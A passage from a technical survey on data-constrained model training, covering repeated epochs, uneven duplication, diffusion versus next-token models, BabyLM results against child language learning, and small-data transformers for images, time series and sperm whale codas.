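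A harder disagreement is over how to use extra computation on a fixed dataset. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended putting slightly more of it into epochs than into model size. Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and, past a certain compute budget, fewer epochs. To test this, they trained the model that each group's formula gave. With 500 million unique tokens and the larger of two compute budgets, Muennighoff and colleagues' effective-data formula gave a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven epochs, which reached a perplexity of 19.3. Lovelace and colleagues' formula gave one with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three epochs, which reached 17.7.

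The reanalysis attributes the older advice to the constants behind it. Muennighoff's team took the constants of the underlying 2022 law from other people's training runs, and those constants explain only 71% of the variation in the team's own single-epoch runs. Constants fitted to the team's single-epoch runs explain 99%, and with them the effective-data formula also favours larger models. The reanalysis is convincing for small datasets. At 25 billion unique tokens, however, Muennighoff's team trained a model with 27% fewer parameters than the 2022 law recommended, for more epochs, and it outperformed the recommended model. Nobody has repeated that comparison with the model the new formula recommends.

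Chai and Xiong's results fall in between. In their fitted formula, model size and the number of epochs grow at about the same rate until the loss stops improving. For 500 million unique tokens, the loss stops improving at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. They used no weight decay and note that with strong weight decay and ensembles, the loss can keep falling as models grow.

Published numbers also depend on when the researchers measured the loss. Most of these studies report it at the end of training, but *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) models the lowest held-out loss during the run, since a developer can stop there. For a small dataset, stopping when the held-out loss rises is a simple protection against a badly chosen number of epochs.

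### Uneven repetition

Real datasets often repeat some examples far more than others, for example when a web page has many copies. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues measured the effect in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026). They drew 90% of the training tokens from documents that appeared once and 10% from a small pool of documents that they repeated many times. They varied the size of the pool and kept the total number of tokens fixed.

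The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. The worst case was a pool of about 4.5 million tokens replayed 155 times for a model with 344 million parameters, and about 50,000 tokens replayed 1,400 times for one with 34 million. A large pool replayed a few times is nearly as good as fresh data, and a tiny pool takes little capacity to memorise. In between, the pool is small enough for the model to memorise but large enough that memorising it interferes with what else the model learns. The same peak appeared in a linear regression with duplicated examples, so it isn't specific to transformers.

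At the peak, the loss was between 1.0% and 4.2% higher than without repetition. Loss falls slowly as computation increases, so even a small rise in loss is equivalent to a large cut in computation. The 344-million-parameter model did no better than a run without repetition that used 67% of the computation. If the repeated tokens had only been useless, it would have matched a run that used about 90%. The 67% figure comes from a curve fitted to six runs, so it is less certain than the existence of the peak.

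The order of the repeats matters too. Chai and Xiong compared ordinary epochs with a schedule that repeated each portion of the data several times in a row before moving on. The consecutive schedule raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte of text, while shuffling the portions within each epoch changed it by less than 0.01. Repetition also did more harm when the data was more predictable. After 16 epochs, the loss of a model trained on code was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest value, while the loss of one trained on books was still at its lowest.

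Varying how the text is split into tokens can make repeats less alike. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, this lowered the loss by 0.154 bits per byte at 16 epochs but slightly raised it at four or fewer. With a small dataset, it is therefore better to remove duplicates before training, spread the repeats out, and vary the tokenization only if many epochs are necessary.

### Diffusion models on scarce data

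A different proposal is to change what the model predicts. A masked diffusion language model is usually a transformer that trains on text with a random share of the tokens hidden, and predicts the hidden tokens from the visible tokens on both sides. It generates text by starting with a fully hidden sequence and filling it in over several steps. Training hides different tokens in each epoch, so the model rarely gets exactly the same problem twice.

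In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 diffusion models and 100 next-token models on 25 million to 100 million unique tokens. Next-token models were better at first. On 100 million tokens, they reached their lowest loss, 3.71, after 50 epochs and then overfitted. Diffusion models reached 3.55 after 500 epochs and were still improving. In the effective-data formula, R* was about 500 for diffusion models and 31 for next-token models.

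Diffusion's advantage appears only after a lot of computation. The computation needed for diffusion to overtake next-token prediction grew as U^2.17, where U is the dataset size, so doubling the dataset multiplies it by about 4.5. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reported the same crossover on larger datasets, starting at 500 million unique tokens, and estimated that diffusion models use data more than three times as efficiently.

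Both types of model in Prabhudesai's comparison had a weight decay of 0.1, the value that Kim's team found far too low for next-token models on scarce data. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 million tokens with models of 257 million parameters:

| Weight decay | Next-token model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

Diffusion's lead disappeared with strong weight decay. The loss given for diffusion is an upper bound on its true loss, so the remaining difference doesn't show that next-token prediction is better. Results at two other model sizes were similar.

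Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, tested which parts of the diffusion method improve results. They trained models with 600 million parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens and averaged their scores on six benchmarks. An ordinary next-token model scored 46.8% and a diffusion model 48.1%. A next-token model trained with randomly hidden input tokens scored 48.0%, so hiding tokens accounted for nearly all of diffusion's gain. Next-token models with simpler regularisation scored higher than the diffusion model, reaching 50.0% with a weight decay of 0.5 and 51.3% with dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units during training.

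Prabhudesai's team also tried hiding input tokens from a next-token model and saw no improvement. They attributed diffusion's advantage to practice at predicting tokens in many different orders. A next-token model trained on 16 different orderings of each sequence came close to the diffusion model's loss. Both explanations could be right if many kinds of variation can prevent overfitting, but the lack of improvement from hiding tokens conflicts with Gao's result. The experiments differed in how they hid tokens, in model size and in length of training, and no study has shown which difference caused the conflicting results.

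Hiding tokens seems to help even when weight decay is already strong. Xu and colleagues trained next-token models on each sequence twice, once intact and once with random tokens hidden. The loss fell at every model size, by 0.006 nats at 72 million parameters and 0.03 at 1.4 billion, a gain equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique data. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) trained one model on both next-token prediction and masked diffusion, and reported that it learned quickly and did not overfit even after many repetitions.

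Earlier work estimated that diffusion needs 16 times as much computation as next-token prediction, but that estimate may be out of date. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), which compares about 1,700 models, found that diffusion pretraining needs far less. This makes diffusion more practical, but it doesn't change the comparison on scarce data. A well-regularised next-token model performs about as well there, and diffusion's threefold advantage seems to come mostly from a weak baseline.

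### Patterns missing from the sample

Repetition gives a model more exposures to facts in the dataset, but none to facts the dataset lacks. A fact that appears 10 times reaches 100 exposures after 10 epochs. The added exposures repeat the same wording, which makes the fact harder to use, as with Allen-Zhu and Li's fixed biographies.

The same limit applies to weak correlations. In the earlier example of two words ten tokens apart, training for ten epochs on the million tokens would raise the joint occurrences from 110 to 1,100 and the number expected by chance from 100 to 1,000. The random variation would also grow tenfold, to 100, so the link would be no easier to tell from coincidence. Ten million fresh tokens would give about the same counts with a variation of only about 32, so the link would stand out.

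Ensembles and distillation have the same limit. The text a teacher model generates can contain only information from the original data and from the assumptions built into the teacher's architecture and training. The fivefold gain that Kim and colleagues estimated measures how much ordinary training leaves unused in a dataset. These methods might produce a much better model of one patient's heart from the hospital's single long recording, but the sample would still include only one patient.

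## What language models learn from as many words as a child hears

The clearest evidence of how much models can learn from a small dataset comes from language. Researchers have trained models on between a million and tens of billions of words of text, and tested them on one grammatical rule at a time. Many researchers try to match the number of words a child hears, usually put at 10 million to 100 million. Transformers trained on that much text learn most of the common rules of English grammar but little about the world.

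### Grammar and knowledge at different corpus sizes

In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) tested small versions of RoBERTa, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden words. Three had trained on 1 million words of Wikipedia and self-published books, three on 10 million, three on 100 million and three on 1 billion. The researchers compared them with the original RoBERTa, which had trained on about 30 billion words.

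The main grammar test was BLiMP, which has 67,000 pairs of nearly identical sentences. Only one sentence in each pair is acceptable. For example, one might contain "these books" and the other "these book". A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Pattern | 1 million words | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion | 30 billion | People |
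|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("these books") | 61 | 91 | 94 | 96 | 97 | 92 |
| Subject and verb ("the books are") | 53 | 78 | 84 | 90 | 92 | 91 |
| Question word and gap | 61 | 67 | 77 | 83 | 90 | 87 |
| Islands | 49 | 51 | 62 | 67 | 81 | 85 |
| Quantifiers | 66 | 61 | 62 | 67 | 70 | 87 |
| All of BLiMP | 59 | 72 | 78 | 82 | 85 | 89 |

In "What did you say she bought?", the question word belongs to a gap after "bought". Islands are parts of a sentence that cannot contain a gap for a question word outside them, so "What did you laugh because she bought?" is wrong. The quantifier pairs include subtle contrasts, such as the one between "Nobody ate more than two cookies" and the odder "Nobody ate at least two cookies". None of the models learned these well.

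Agreement usually links nearby words and occurs in most sentences, while question-word links are longer and rarer. The order of learning therefore fits both the distance and rarity theories, but doesn't show which factor matters more. Zhang and colleagues estimate that models make 90% of the possible progress on question words and islands between 1 million and 100 million words. Their scores suggest a slower rise, since by 100 million words the models had made about half of the total gain on question words and 40% of the gain on islands.

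A model that predicts each word from counts of what followed the previous four words scores only 60.5% on BLiMP, despite training on about three billion tokens of news text. RoBERTa scored slightly lower when trained on 1 million words and far higher when trained on 10 million, so by 10 million words it had learned structure that such counts don't capture.

Models needed much more text to acquire knowledge. When Zhang and colleagues tested whether models could use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, scores rose clearly only between 1 billion and 30 billion words. On SuperGLUE, a set of reading and reasoning tasks for which each model received further training, most scores improved fastest beyond 1 billion words and were still rising at 30 billion.

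Some of this apparent need for text may have been a need for longer training. Raffel and colleagues found in 2020 that models trained on about 500 million words did roughly as well on such tasks as models trained on 34 billion. They gave every model the same number of training steps, so the models with less text were trained on it many times, whereas the small RoBERTa models stopped training early. The upper end of the table, 30 billion words, is also dated. It is less than 1% of the ten trillion or more tokens that developers now use to train a large model.

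### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM is an annual competition, started in 2023, to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest corpus, which contains 28.4 million words from conversations with children, 25.5 million from children's stories, 21.8 million from film subtitles, 15.3 million from Simple English Wikipedia and about 8 million from other dialogue. Entrants may substitute their own text within the word limit. Since 2025, a model may read no more than ten times the limit during training, counting repeats. The organisers set this cap because they consider hundreds of passes over the same text unlike a child's experience, and because they want to reduce the advantage of teams with more computing power.

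Many entrants try curriculum learning, which presents simple text before complex text, but it has not consistently helped. Changes to the architecture or the training objective have worked better. The 2023 winner, ELC-BERT, fed each layer a weighted mix of the outputs of all earlier layers. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, was a single network trained both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next token. In 2025, the best entry on language tasks in the 100-million-word track was a masked diffusion model. The best in the 10-million-word track, AMLM, hid the words it predicted poorly more often than those it predicted well.

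*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) compares the 2025 winners' average scores across the language tasks with those of two baselines that the organisers trained for ten epochs.

| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 baseline | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| Best GPT-BERT baseline | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| 2025 winner | 58.3 | 58.4 |

On these tests, GPT-BERT scored higher with 10 million words than GPT-2 did with 100 million, so the better design outweighed a tenfold difference in data. GPT-2 is a weak baseline, though, because the organisers deliberately trained it with a simple recipe. Progress has also been uneven, since the 2025 winner in the larger track scored well below the design that won in 2024.

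The 2026 tests separate grammar from several kinds of knowledge. EWoK tests basic knowledge of the world, COMPS the properties of concepts, and GlobalPIQA practical common sense. Entity tracking tests whether a model can follow objects as people move them between boxes. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) describes an entry that ranked sixth of 55 in the 100-million-word track at the time of writing. Some of its attention heads pass on how two tokens compare instead of the earlier token's content. The next table compares the entry's scores with those of the official GPT-2 baseline. The baseline's scores for 10 million words come from *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) and the guessing rates from *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026).

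| Test | Guessing | GPT-2, 10 million words | GPT-2, 100 million words | Relational model, 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 50.0 | 65.2 | 74.7 | 79.5 |
| World knowledge (EWoK) | 50.0 | 50.6 | 54.4 | 59.5 |
| Concepts (COMPS) | 50.0 | 51.8 | 55.9 | 59.2 |
| Entity tracking | 20.0 | 19.1 | 16.9 | 20.9 |
| Common sense (GlobalPIQA) | 37.5 | 35.1 | 36.6 | 36.2 |

The relational model's 59.5% was the highest EWoK score in its track at the time, but it is less than ten points above chance. Scores on entity tracking and common sense remain at about chance. Entity tracking scores are also noisy, since three of the team's models that differed only in their random starting points scored 21%, 21% and 34%. The comparison with GPT-2 isn't controlled, because the relational model has three times as many parameters and was trained with a different optimiser.

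On grammar, small-data models come close to models trained on far more text. The best English BLiMP score on the 2026 leaderboard in early May was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), compared with 85.4% for RoBERTa, which was trained on 300 times as many words. In 2025, some entries trained on 100 million words did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but all of them scored lower than it on GLUE, an older set of tasks like those in SuperGLUE. BLiMP therefore doesn't measure most of what the larger model learned from its additional data.

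The result also holds for Dutch and Chinese. In a new multilingual track, the best scores in May were 81.7% on a Dutch version of BLiMP and 78.6% on a Chinese one, with 50 million words of training data in each language. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because each language has its own test.

The choice of text can matter as much as the amount. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) compares models trained on 10 million words of the BabyLM corpus with models trained on the same amount of text from Britannica. The models trained on BabyLM text scored 7 to 8 points higher on BLiMP and 17 to 22 points lower on entity tracking.

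Models trained on so few words also can't reliably learn a new task from examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues tried prompting instead of further training in their tests, but the small training sets made the results unreliable. They cite a 2022 finding by Olsson and colleagues that the attention mechanism behind this ability develops only after 2.5 billion to 5 billion training tokens. Even ten passes over 100 million words provide only about 1.3 billion tokens.

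### Rules with exceptions

Corpus studies can't show exactly how many examples a rule needs, because real text contains many rules at once and most have exceptions. A child learning English plurals hears "dogs" and "cups" but also "sheep" and "children", and has to work out whether adding -s is the general rule. The linguist Charles Yang proposed a precise limit in 2016, the Tolerance Principle. A learner can generalise a rule that covers N different items only if the number of exceptions is at most

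N / ln N

The principle assumes that a speaker checks the known exceptions before applying the rule. If there are too many exceptions, memorising every item separately is quicker. The limit is 5.8 exceptions for 16 items, or 36%, and 145 exceptions for 1,000 items, or 14.5%. A learner who finds too many exceptions can look for rules within smaller groups. *The Greedy and Recursive Search for Morphological Productivity* (2021) gives the example of German, where none of the five plural endings covers enough nouns to be the general rule, so a child has to sort nouns by gender and sound first.

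Experiments with infants support the principle. Shi and Emond reported in 2023 that 14-month-olds learned a word-order rule when 11 sentences followed it and 5 broke it, but not when 10 followed it and 6 broke it.

In *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, Adam Friedman, Stevan Harnad and Rushen Shi tested whether the same limit applies to BabyBERTa, a small version of RoBERTa designed for child-sized corpora. They trained many copies from scratch on artificial datasets that varied in size and share of exceptions. In the first experiment, each sentence had three made-up words followed by the same words in another order. The rule was ABC-BAC, and exceptions had the form ABC-ACB. The test used words absent from the training sentences and checked whether the model gave ABC-BAC a higher probability than ABC-CAB, an order that did not appear in training. The second experiment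 used strings of 16 binary digits, with the rule that the first digit is 1.

| Rule | Passes over the data | Examples needed to beat guessing, with no exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Word order | 4 | More than 4,000 |
| Word order | 10 | Between 1,000 and 2,000 |
| First digit is 1 | 4 | About 400 |
| First digit is 1 | 10 | About 200 |

The prediction failed in both experiments. Accuracy fell gradually as the share of exceptions rose, with no significant drop at N / ln N, and often remained high well above that limit. Under the principle, only the number of different items should matter, but BabyBERTa learned about as much from 4,000 sentences read ten times as from 10,000 read four times, which is 40,000 presentations in both cases.

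Neither test directly measures whether a model applies the rule to new items by default. In the digit experiment, for instance, a model that only tracks frequencies will favour 1 whenever most training strings start with it. But if a model had switched from memorising to generalising at the predicted limit, its accuracy should still have jumped there.

Infants have learned a similar word-order rule from far less data, just 8 sentences repeated four times each. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the infants had been hearing speech for over a year, while each copy of BabyBERTa started with random parameters. A closer comparison would begin with a model already trained on some language.

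### How far models lag behind children

Children reach adult-like grammar by about age five, after hearing roughly 50 million words, according to studies cited in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). A training set of ten trillion tokens has about 150,000 times as many words. That ratio exaggerates the difference in learning ability, because a large model also learns programming, medicine and dozens of languages. A fairer comparison is to train a model on as many words as a child hears and then test its grammar.

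The best published BLiMP scores that Bazin and colleagues found are 81% with 10 million words and 86% with 100 million, both from GPT-BERT. An individual adult scores about 89%, and the majority verdict of 20 adults about 96%. The 86% is less impressive than it looks. Two-thirds of GPT-BERT's training text came from outside the BabyLM corpus, and half of that was Cosmopedia, a collection that a large language model wrote. The 2024 rules also allowed unlimited passes, whereas a child hears each sentence once. (The organisers had argued that people can relearn from memories of what they heard.)

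Models do much worse on the rare constructions that linguists use to argue about how children learn. To turn "The boy who is tall is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front. A rule that moves the first one gives "Is the boy who tall is happy?" Models trained on 9.6 million words from conversations with children did not follow the correct rule. In a separate study, GPT-2 models were barely better than chance on question formation, whether they were trained on 10 million words or 50 million.

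Researchers disagree about how to summarise these results. In *Bigger is not always better*, Wilcox (2025) and other BabyLM organisers conclude that models can learn robust linguistic generalisations from a human-scale dataset, though not yet in the way people do. Bazin and colleagues stress that no model consistently matches people. Both are right about different patterns, because models can mostly learn common grammar from this much text but so far not the rarer constructions.

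### Possible reasons for the gap

Noam Chomsky argued in the 1960s that what children hear fits many different grammars, so they must be born with constraints that rule most of them out. This theory would predict the failures on question formation for a learner without such constraints. The failures don't prove the theory, because a different network with no built-in grammar might succeed. Bazin and colleagues conclude that current models neither refute Chomsky's argument nor show that innate grammar is necessary.

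Some evidence suggests that a more general built-in bias helps. When Brasoveanu and colleagues trained models on 10 million words, the best relational model scored 70.7% on BLiMP and the best standard transformer scored 68.2%. The gains were largest on structural patterns such as islands and subject-verb agreement. Increasing the share of relational heads didn't help further. The two kinds of model also differed in other details, so relational attention may not account for the whole gain.

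Children also see and touch what people are talking about. The BabyLM competition has tested a limited version of this by letting models learn from captioned images, but no entry in that track beat the organisers' baselines. In one 2025 study, training on images lowered scores on text-only grammar tests. These results are weak evidence that other senses don't help models learn language, because captioned images are very different from a child's surroundings. The track also had only one entry in 2025, and the image features supplied by the organisers may have limited the models' performance.

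Unlike models trained only on text, children interact with parents, who respond to what they say and adjust their own speech. In BabyLM's interaction track, a larger model could correct or score a small model's writing. None of the entries outperformed the best models trained on text alone. But in the winning entry of 2025, a Llama model scored stories written by the small model, and fewer than a million words of this practice improved the small model's storytelling and entity tracking. Unlike a parent's feedback, these scores drew on what the Llama model had learned from a far larger corpus.

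Child-directed speech alone does not reliably help language models either. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025), in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, compared it with Wikipedia text in English, French and German and found inconsistent results. How much child-directed speech matters for children is also uncertain. English-learning children seem to benefit from it, but Tsimane children in Bolivia hear very little of it and still learn their language.

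Improving the learning objective is the best-supported way to narrow the gap. Models that fill in hidden words generally beat next-token models on BLiMP, and GPT-BERT, which combines both objectives, has done best. This result is more useful for engineering than for explaining how children learn language, because such models use the words on both sides of a hidden word, while a listener hears speech in order.

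Predicting the model's own next internal state is an objective closer to listening, and it is related to the latent prediction that reduced the data needed for the toy grammar. Brasoveanu and colleagues found that adding this objective raised BLiMP accuracy by 0.8 points in a matched comparison with 10 million words. It also made the models' word probabilities better predictors of how long people take to read each word. With 100 million words, the effect on BLiMP was smaller than the variation between random starting points.

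## Training from scratch on small specialised datasets

People who work with machine logs, medical records or animal recordings often hear that they have too little data for a transformer. Transformers assume very little about their data, the argument goes, so they need very many examples to learn what other models have built in, and specialised datasets contain only thousands to millions of tokens. It seems to follow that a transformer trained from scratch on such a dataset (from random parameters, with no other data) will learn only trivial regularities, such as which tokens are common.

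This conclusion is too strong as stated. Transformer-XL, trained on 929,000 words of the Penn Treebank, predicted new text far better than count-based models did, and transformers trained on 10 million words learned most English agreement patterns. A more careful claim is that a transformer can learn something from a small dataset, but a simpler model would learn it equally well. The patterns that would justify using a transformer are long-range, rare or built from many parts, and these take the most data to learn.

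Researchers can test whether a lack of data holds transformers back. If it does, transformers should overtake simpler models when trained on more data, but a better design or training method on the same data should not be enough.

### Images

The best-known support for the first premise is *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020), which compares the Vision Transformer with ResNets, a family of convolutional networks. The Vision Transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Convolutional networks have two useful assumptions built in, that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a shape means the same thing wherever it appears. The Vision Transformer starts training with no information about which patches are next to each other.

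The researchers trained models on three collections of labelled photographs, then fine-tuned and tested them on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 categories. The table gives the accuracy of two sizes of Vision Transformer.

| Training images | 86 million parameters | 307 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 77.9% | 76.5% |
| 14 million | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| 303 million | 84.2% | 87.1% |

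ResNets did better than these transformers when trained on 1.3 million images, but the transformers did better on the larger collections. A second experiment used random subsets of the largest collection and kept the training settings fixed. A small transformer did much worse than a ResNet of similar speed when both trained on 9 million images, but better with 90 million or more.

Adding data therefore reversed the ranking, as the argument implies. But better training on the original 1.3 million images also closed most of the gap. Within months, Touvron, Cord and colleagues trained a network of the same design as the 86-million-parameter model on ImageNet alone. They used heavy augmentation, training on altered copies of each image such as crops, mirror images and blends of two photographs. At the same image resolution, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 83.1%, nearly as high as the original training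 method had achieved with over ten times as many images. At a lower resolution, a transformer trained with a convolutional network as its teacher reached 83.4%, against the teacher's 82.9%. *Going deeper with Image Transformers* (2021) then reported 86.5% for a deeper transformer, again without extra images.

Dosovitskiy's team had already found a smaller gain of this kind. Training a model to fill in hidden image patches before training it on labels raised its accuracy by 2 percentage points, and the gain was similar when the patches came from ImageNet itself.

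Augmentation works on photographs because people know which alterations, such as mirroring a cat, leave the subject the same. It puts into the training data some of the assumptions that a convolutional network has in its architecture. So the first premise is right about the bare architecture, but the amount of data it implies depends heavily on the training recipe. People working with unfamiliar data may not know which alterations are harmless. For example, moving one click in a sperm whale's call might produce a different call.

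ImageNet is also large compared with the datasets most specialists have. CIFAR-10, another image benchmark, has 50,000 small training images. In 2021, Hassani and colleagues trained a transformer with 3.7 million parameters on it from scratch and reached 98% accuracy. Convolutional layers at the input gave their model more built-in assumptions about images than a plain transformer has.

### Time series

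In an influential comparison, simple models forecast numerical data better than transformers did. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested five transformers designed for long forecasts against linear models on nine public datasets. The table gives the mean squared error on five of these datasets for forecasts of the next 96 time steps.

| Dataset | Time steps | Variables | Repeating the last value | Best linear model | Best transformer |
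|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 26,304 | 321 | 1.588 | 0.140 | 0.193 |
| Road traffic | 17,544 | 862 | 2.723 | 0.410 | 0.587 |
| Weather | 52,696 | 21 | 0.259 | 0.176 | 0.217 |
| Exchange rates | 7,588 | 8 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.148 |
| Electrical equipment (ETTh1) | 17,420 | 7 | 1.295 | 0.374 | 0.376 |

All five transformers forecast exchange rates less accurately than a rule that repeats the last value. Zeng and colleagues also scrambled the order of the inputs, which should hurt any model that has learned how a series develops over time. Scrambling changed the exchange-rate error of FEDformer, the strongest of the five transformers, by less than 0.1%, but raised the linear model's error by 27%. It raised FEDformer's error by 73% on the electrical equipment data, which have clear daily cycles. So FEDformer had learned some temporal structure from the equipment data, but apparently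 none from the exchange rates.

These results fit the small-data argument well, and Zeng and colleagues expected readers to blame them on small datasets. They therefore trained each of two transformers on the road traffic data twice, once on the full training set of about 12,280 hours and once on a single year (8,760 hours).

| Model and training set | Error at 96 hours | Error at 192 hours | Error at 336 hours | Error at 720 hours |
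|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEDformer, full set | 0.587 | 0.604 | 0.621 | 0.626 |
| FEDformer, one year | 0.568 | 0.584 | 0.601 | 0.608 |
| Autoformer, full set | 0.613 | 0.616 | 0.622 | 0.660 |
| Autoformer, one year | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.621 | 0.650 |

The error was lower with less data in seven of the eight comparisons. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a whole year of data shows the seasonal pattern more clearly than a longer but incomplete period, and conclude that dataset size is not what limits these models.

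The test is weak evidence because it removed only 29% of the data. That would raise the loss by about 3% under the exponent of 0.095 that Kaplan's team measured for language, and a change in which months the training set covers could easily hide an increase that small. The test also cannot show what ten times as much data would do.

Later replies are stronger evidence because they improved transformers without adding data. In *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (2022), Nie, Nguyen and colleagues made each token a patch of 16 consecutive time steps rather than a single step, and applied the same network to each variable separately. Given the same 336-step history as the linear models, their transformer had lower error on 96-step forecasts: 0.367 against 0.410 for road traffic, and 0.130 against 0.140 for electricity use. Sharing one network across 862 road sensors also gives it 862 series to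 learn from, though those from neighbouring roads are far from independent.

Poor results can also come from how a transformer is trained. In 2024, Ilbert, Odonnat and colleagues gave a transformer an artificial forecasting problem with a linear solution. The network could represent the solution, but ordinary training did not find it. A different optimiser greatly improved the result. Much of transformers' early failure on time series therefore came from their design and training.

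Built-in assumptions help when data are scarce. *Model scale versus domain knowledge in statistical forecasting of chaotic systems* (2023) compared 24 forecasting methods, including Zeng's linear models, on 135 simulated chaotic systems. Large general-purpose models gave the best long-range forecasts when data were plentiful, but methods that incorporate physics kept an advantage when data were limited.

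### Sperm whale codas

Sperm whales communicate in codas, short patterns of clicks that usually last a second or two. In a 2022 roadmap from Project CETI, a group that studies this communication, Andreas, Beguš and colleagues estimated that nearly continuous recording of 50 to 400 whales could yield 400 million to 4 billion coda clicks a year. At five clicks per coda, that is 80 million to 800 million codas. By comparison, for *WhAM*, Paradise, Muralikrishnan and colleagues (2025) assembled 2,507 codas recorded over thirteen years and 7,653 more recent ones. Together, these are about six hours of sound.

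The number of independent examples is smaller still. *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations* describes recordings made between 2005 and 2018 in about 2,000 square kilometres of sea off Dominica. *Individual, unit and vocal clan level identity cues in sperm whale codas* attributes 4,116 codas from these waters to nine social units, averaging eight whales each. A model trained on such data could learn a lot about these units but little about how sperm whales differ around the world.

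Simple baselines are also hard to beat on codas. In the same study, two of the 21 coda types made up 39% and 26% of the codas after noise was removed. A model that always predicts the most common type would be right 39% of the time. A model that uses only the type frequencies would have a loss of at most 2.1 nats, compared with 3.0 for one that gives all 21 types equal probability. *Evidence of social learning across symbolic cultural barriers in sperm whales* (2023) models the order of clicks within a coda with variable-length Markov chains, which are counting models that keep a longer context only where it improves prediction.

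Ten thousand codas can still reveal weak links between common types. If the two most common types occurred independently, one would follow the other at a given distance about 1,000 times, with a random variation of about 32, so a 10% excess would be detectable. Links between the other types are much harder to detect. Eighteen of these types average 1.6% of codas each, so one would follow another at a given distance fewer than three times by chance. Only a link that made this number several times larger would be detectable.

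Transformers have found structure in datasets of roughly this size. For *WhaleLM*, Sharma and colleagues trained sequence models on the timing of clicks, then altered the training data to see which changes made predictions worse. Changing the order did, and the models used up to eight previous codas in an exchange. Counting models could not use such a long context directly, because 21 coda types can form 38 billion sequences of eight. *Exploring statistical relations between coda sequences of Dominica sperm whale pairs* (Assayag, Gero and colleagues, 2026) compared transformers with an LSTM and a hidden Markov model, a simpler statistical method, and found that up to ten preceding codas from one whale helped to predict the other whale's next coda.

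A model may depend on the previous eight or ten codas even if whales have no grammar of that length. Earlier codas also reveal which whales are present and what they are doing, and both change slowly, so a model that used codas only as clues to the speaker would also improve with a longer context. Order would still matter to such a model, because recent codas are better clues than old ones. *Rhythm of the Deep* (2026), which analysed 1,952 codas from 63 recordings, did not establish a general higher-order rule once it applied stricter controls.

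The *WhaleLM* models also predicted behaviour from codas. R&D World, a trade publication, reports 72% accuracy for what the whales were doing at the time and 86% for what they did next. How impressive these figures are depends on how common each behaviour is. If whales dived next in 80% of cases, a model that always predicted a dive would be 80% accurate.

Paradise's team instead fine-tuned a network already trained on 797,000 music tracks, so their results are weak evidence about training from scratch. The network can turn other sounds into coda-like audio. Five experts could tell its codas from real ones better than chance, but they mistook 36% of the real codas for synthetic ones. On an automatic measure of acoustic similarity, converted electronic beeps came about as close to real codas as converted real codas did. The network has evidently learned what a coda sounds like, but these results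 don't show whether it has learned how whales combine codas.

### How much data translation would take

Translating codas might need less data than modelling them. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, studied how many source texts a learner needs when nobody can provide example translations. The learner has a set of candidate translators and a prior, which is a model of how plausible any English translation is. It picks the candidate whose translations are most plausible overall. In one of their two models of language, leaving out constants, the error is at most

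ln(number of candidate translators) / (α × m)

where m is the number of source texts and α is the share of possible texts that are nonsense in both languages. If the source language has fewer than m different texts, that smaller number replaces m. A nearly matching lower bound shows that this result cannot be improved much.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 21 coda types has one of 100 possible meanings, and that a text is an exchange of ten codas. The logarithm of the number of ways to match types with meanings is about 94. With α at 0.1 and an error of 10%, the formula gives 9,400 exchanges, or 94,000 codas. That is about nine times as many as Paradise's team had, but about 0.1% of the roadmap's lowest estimate for a single year. A translator needs fewer examples than a language model because the prior supplies knowledge of what whales are likely to talk about, so the translator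 does not have to learn it.

The prior is also the weak point. A language model trained on human text would have to judge whether a translated whale conversation is plausible, and nobody knows how well it could. The second model of language shows a further limit. It treats a language as a network of facts that connect concepts, such as which animal eats which. The error bound, again without constants, is

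log(n) / (α² × d) + (1/α) × √(r × log(n) / m)

Here r and n are the numbers of concepts in the source and target languages, d is the average number of facts per concept, and α measures how far the two languages' facts agree. More recordings shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. If whale communication contains few facts per concept, several translations will fit it equally well, no matter how many codas researchers collect.

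### Single-cell data and health records

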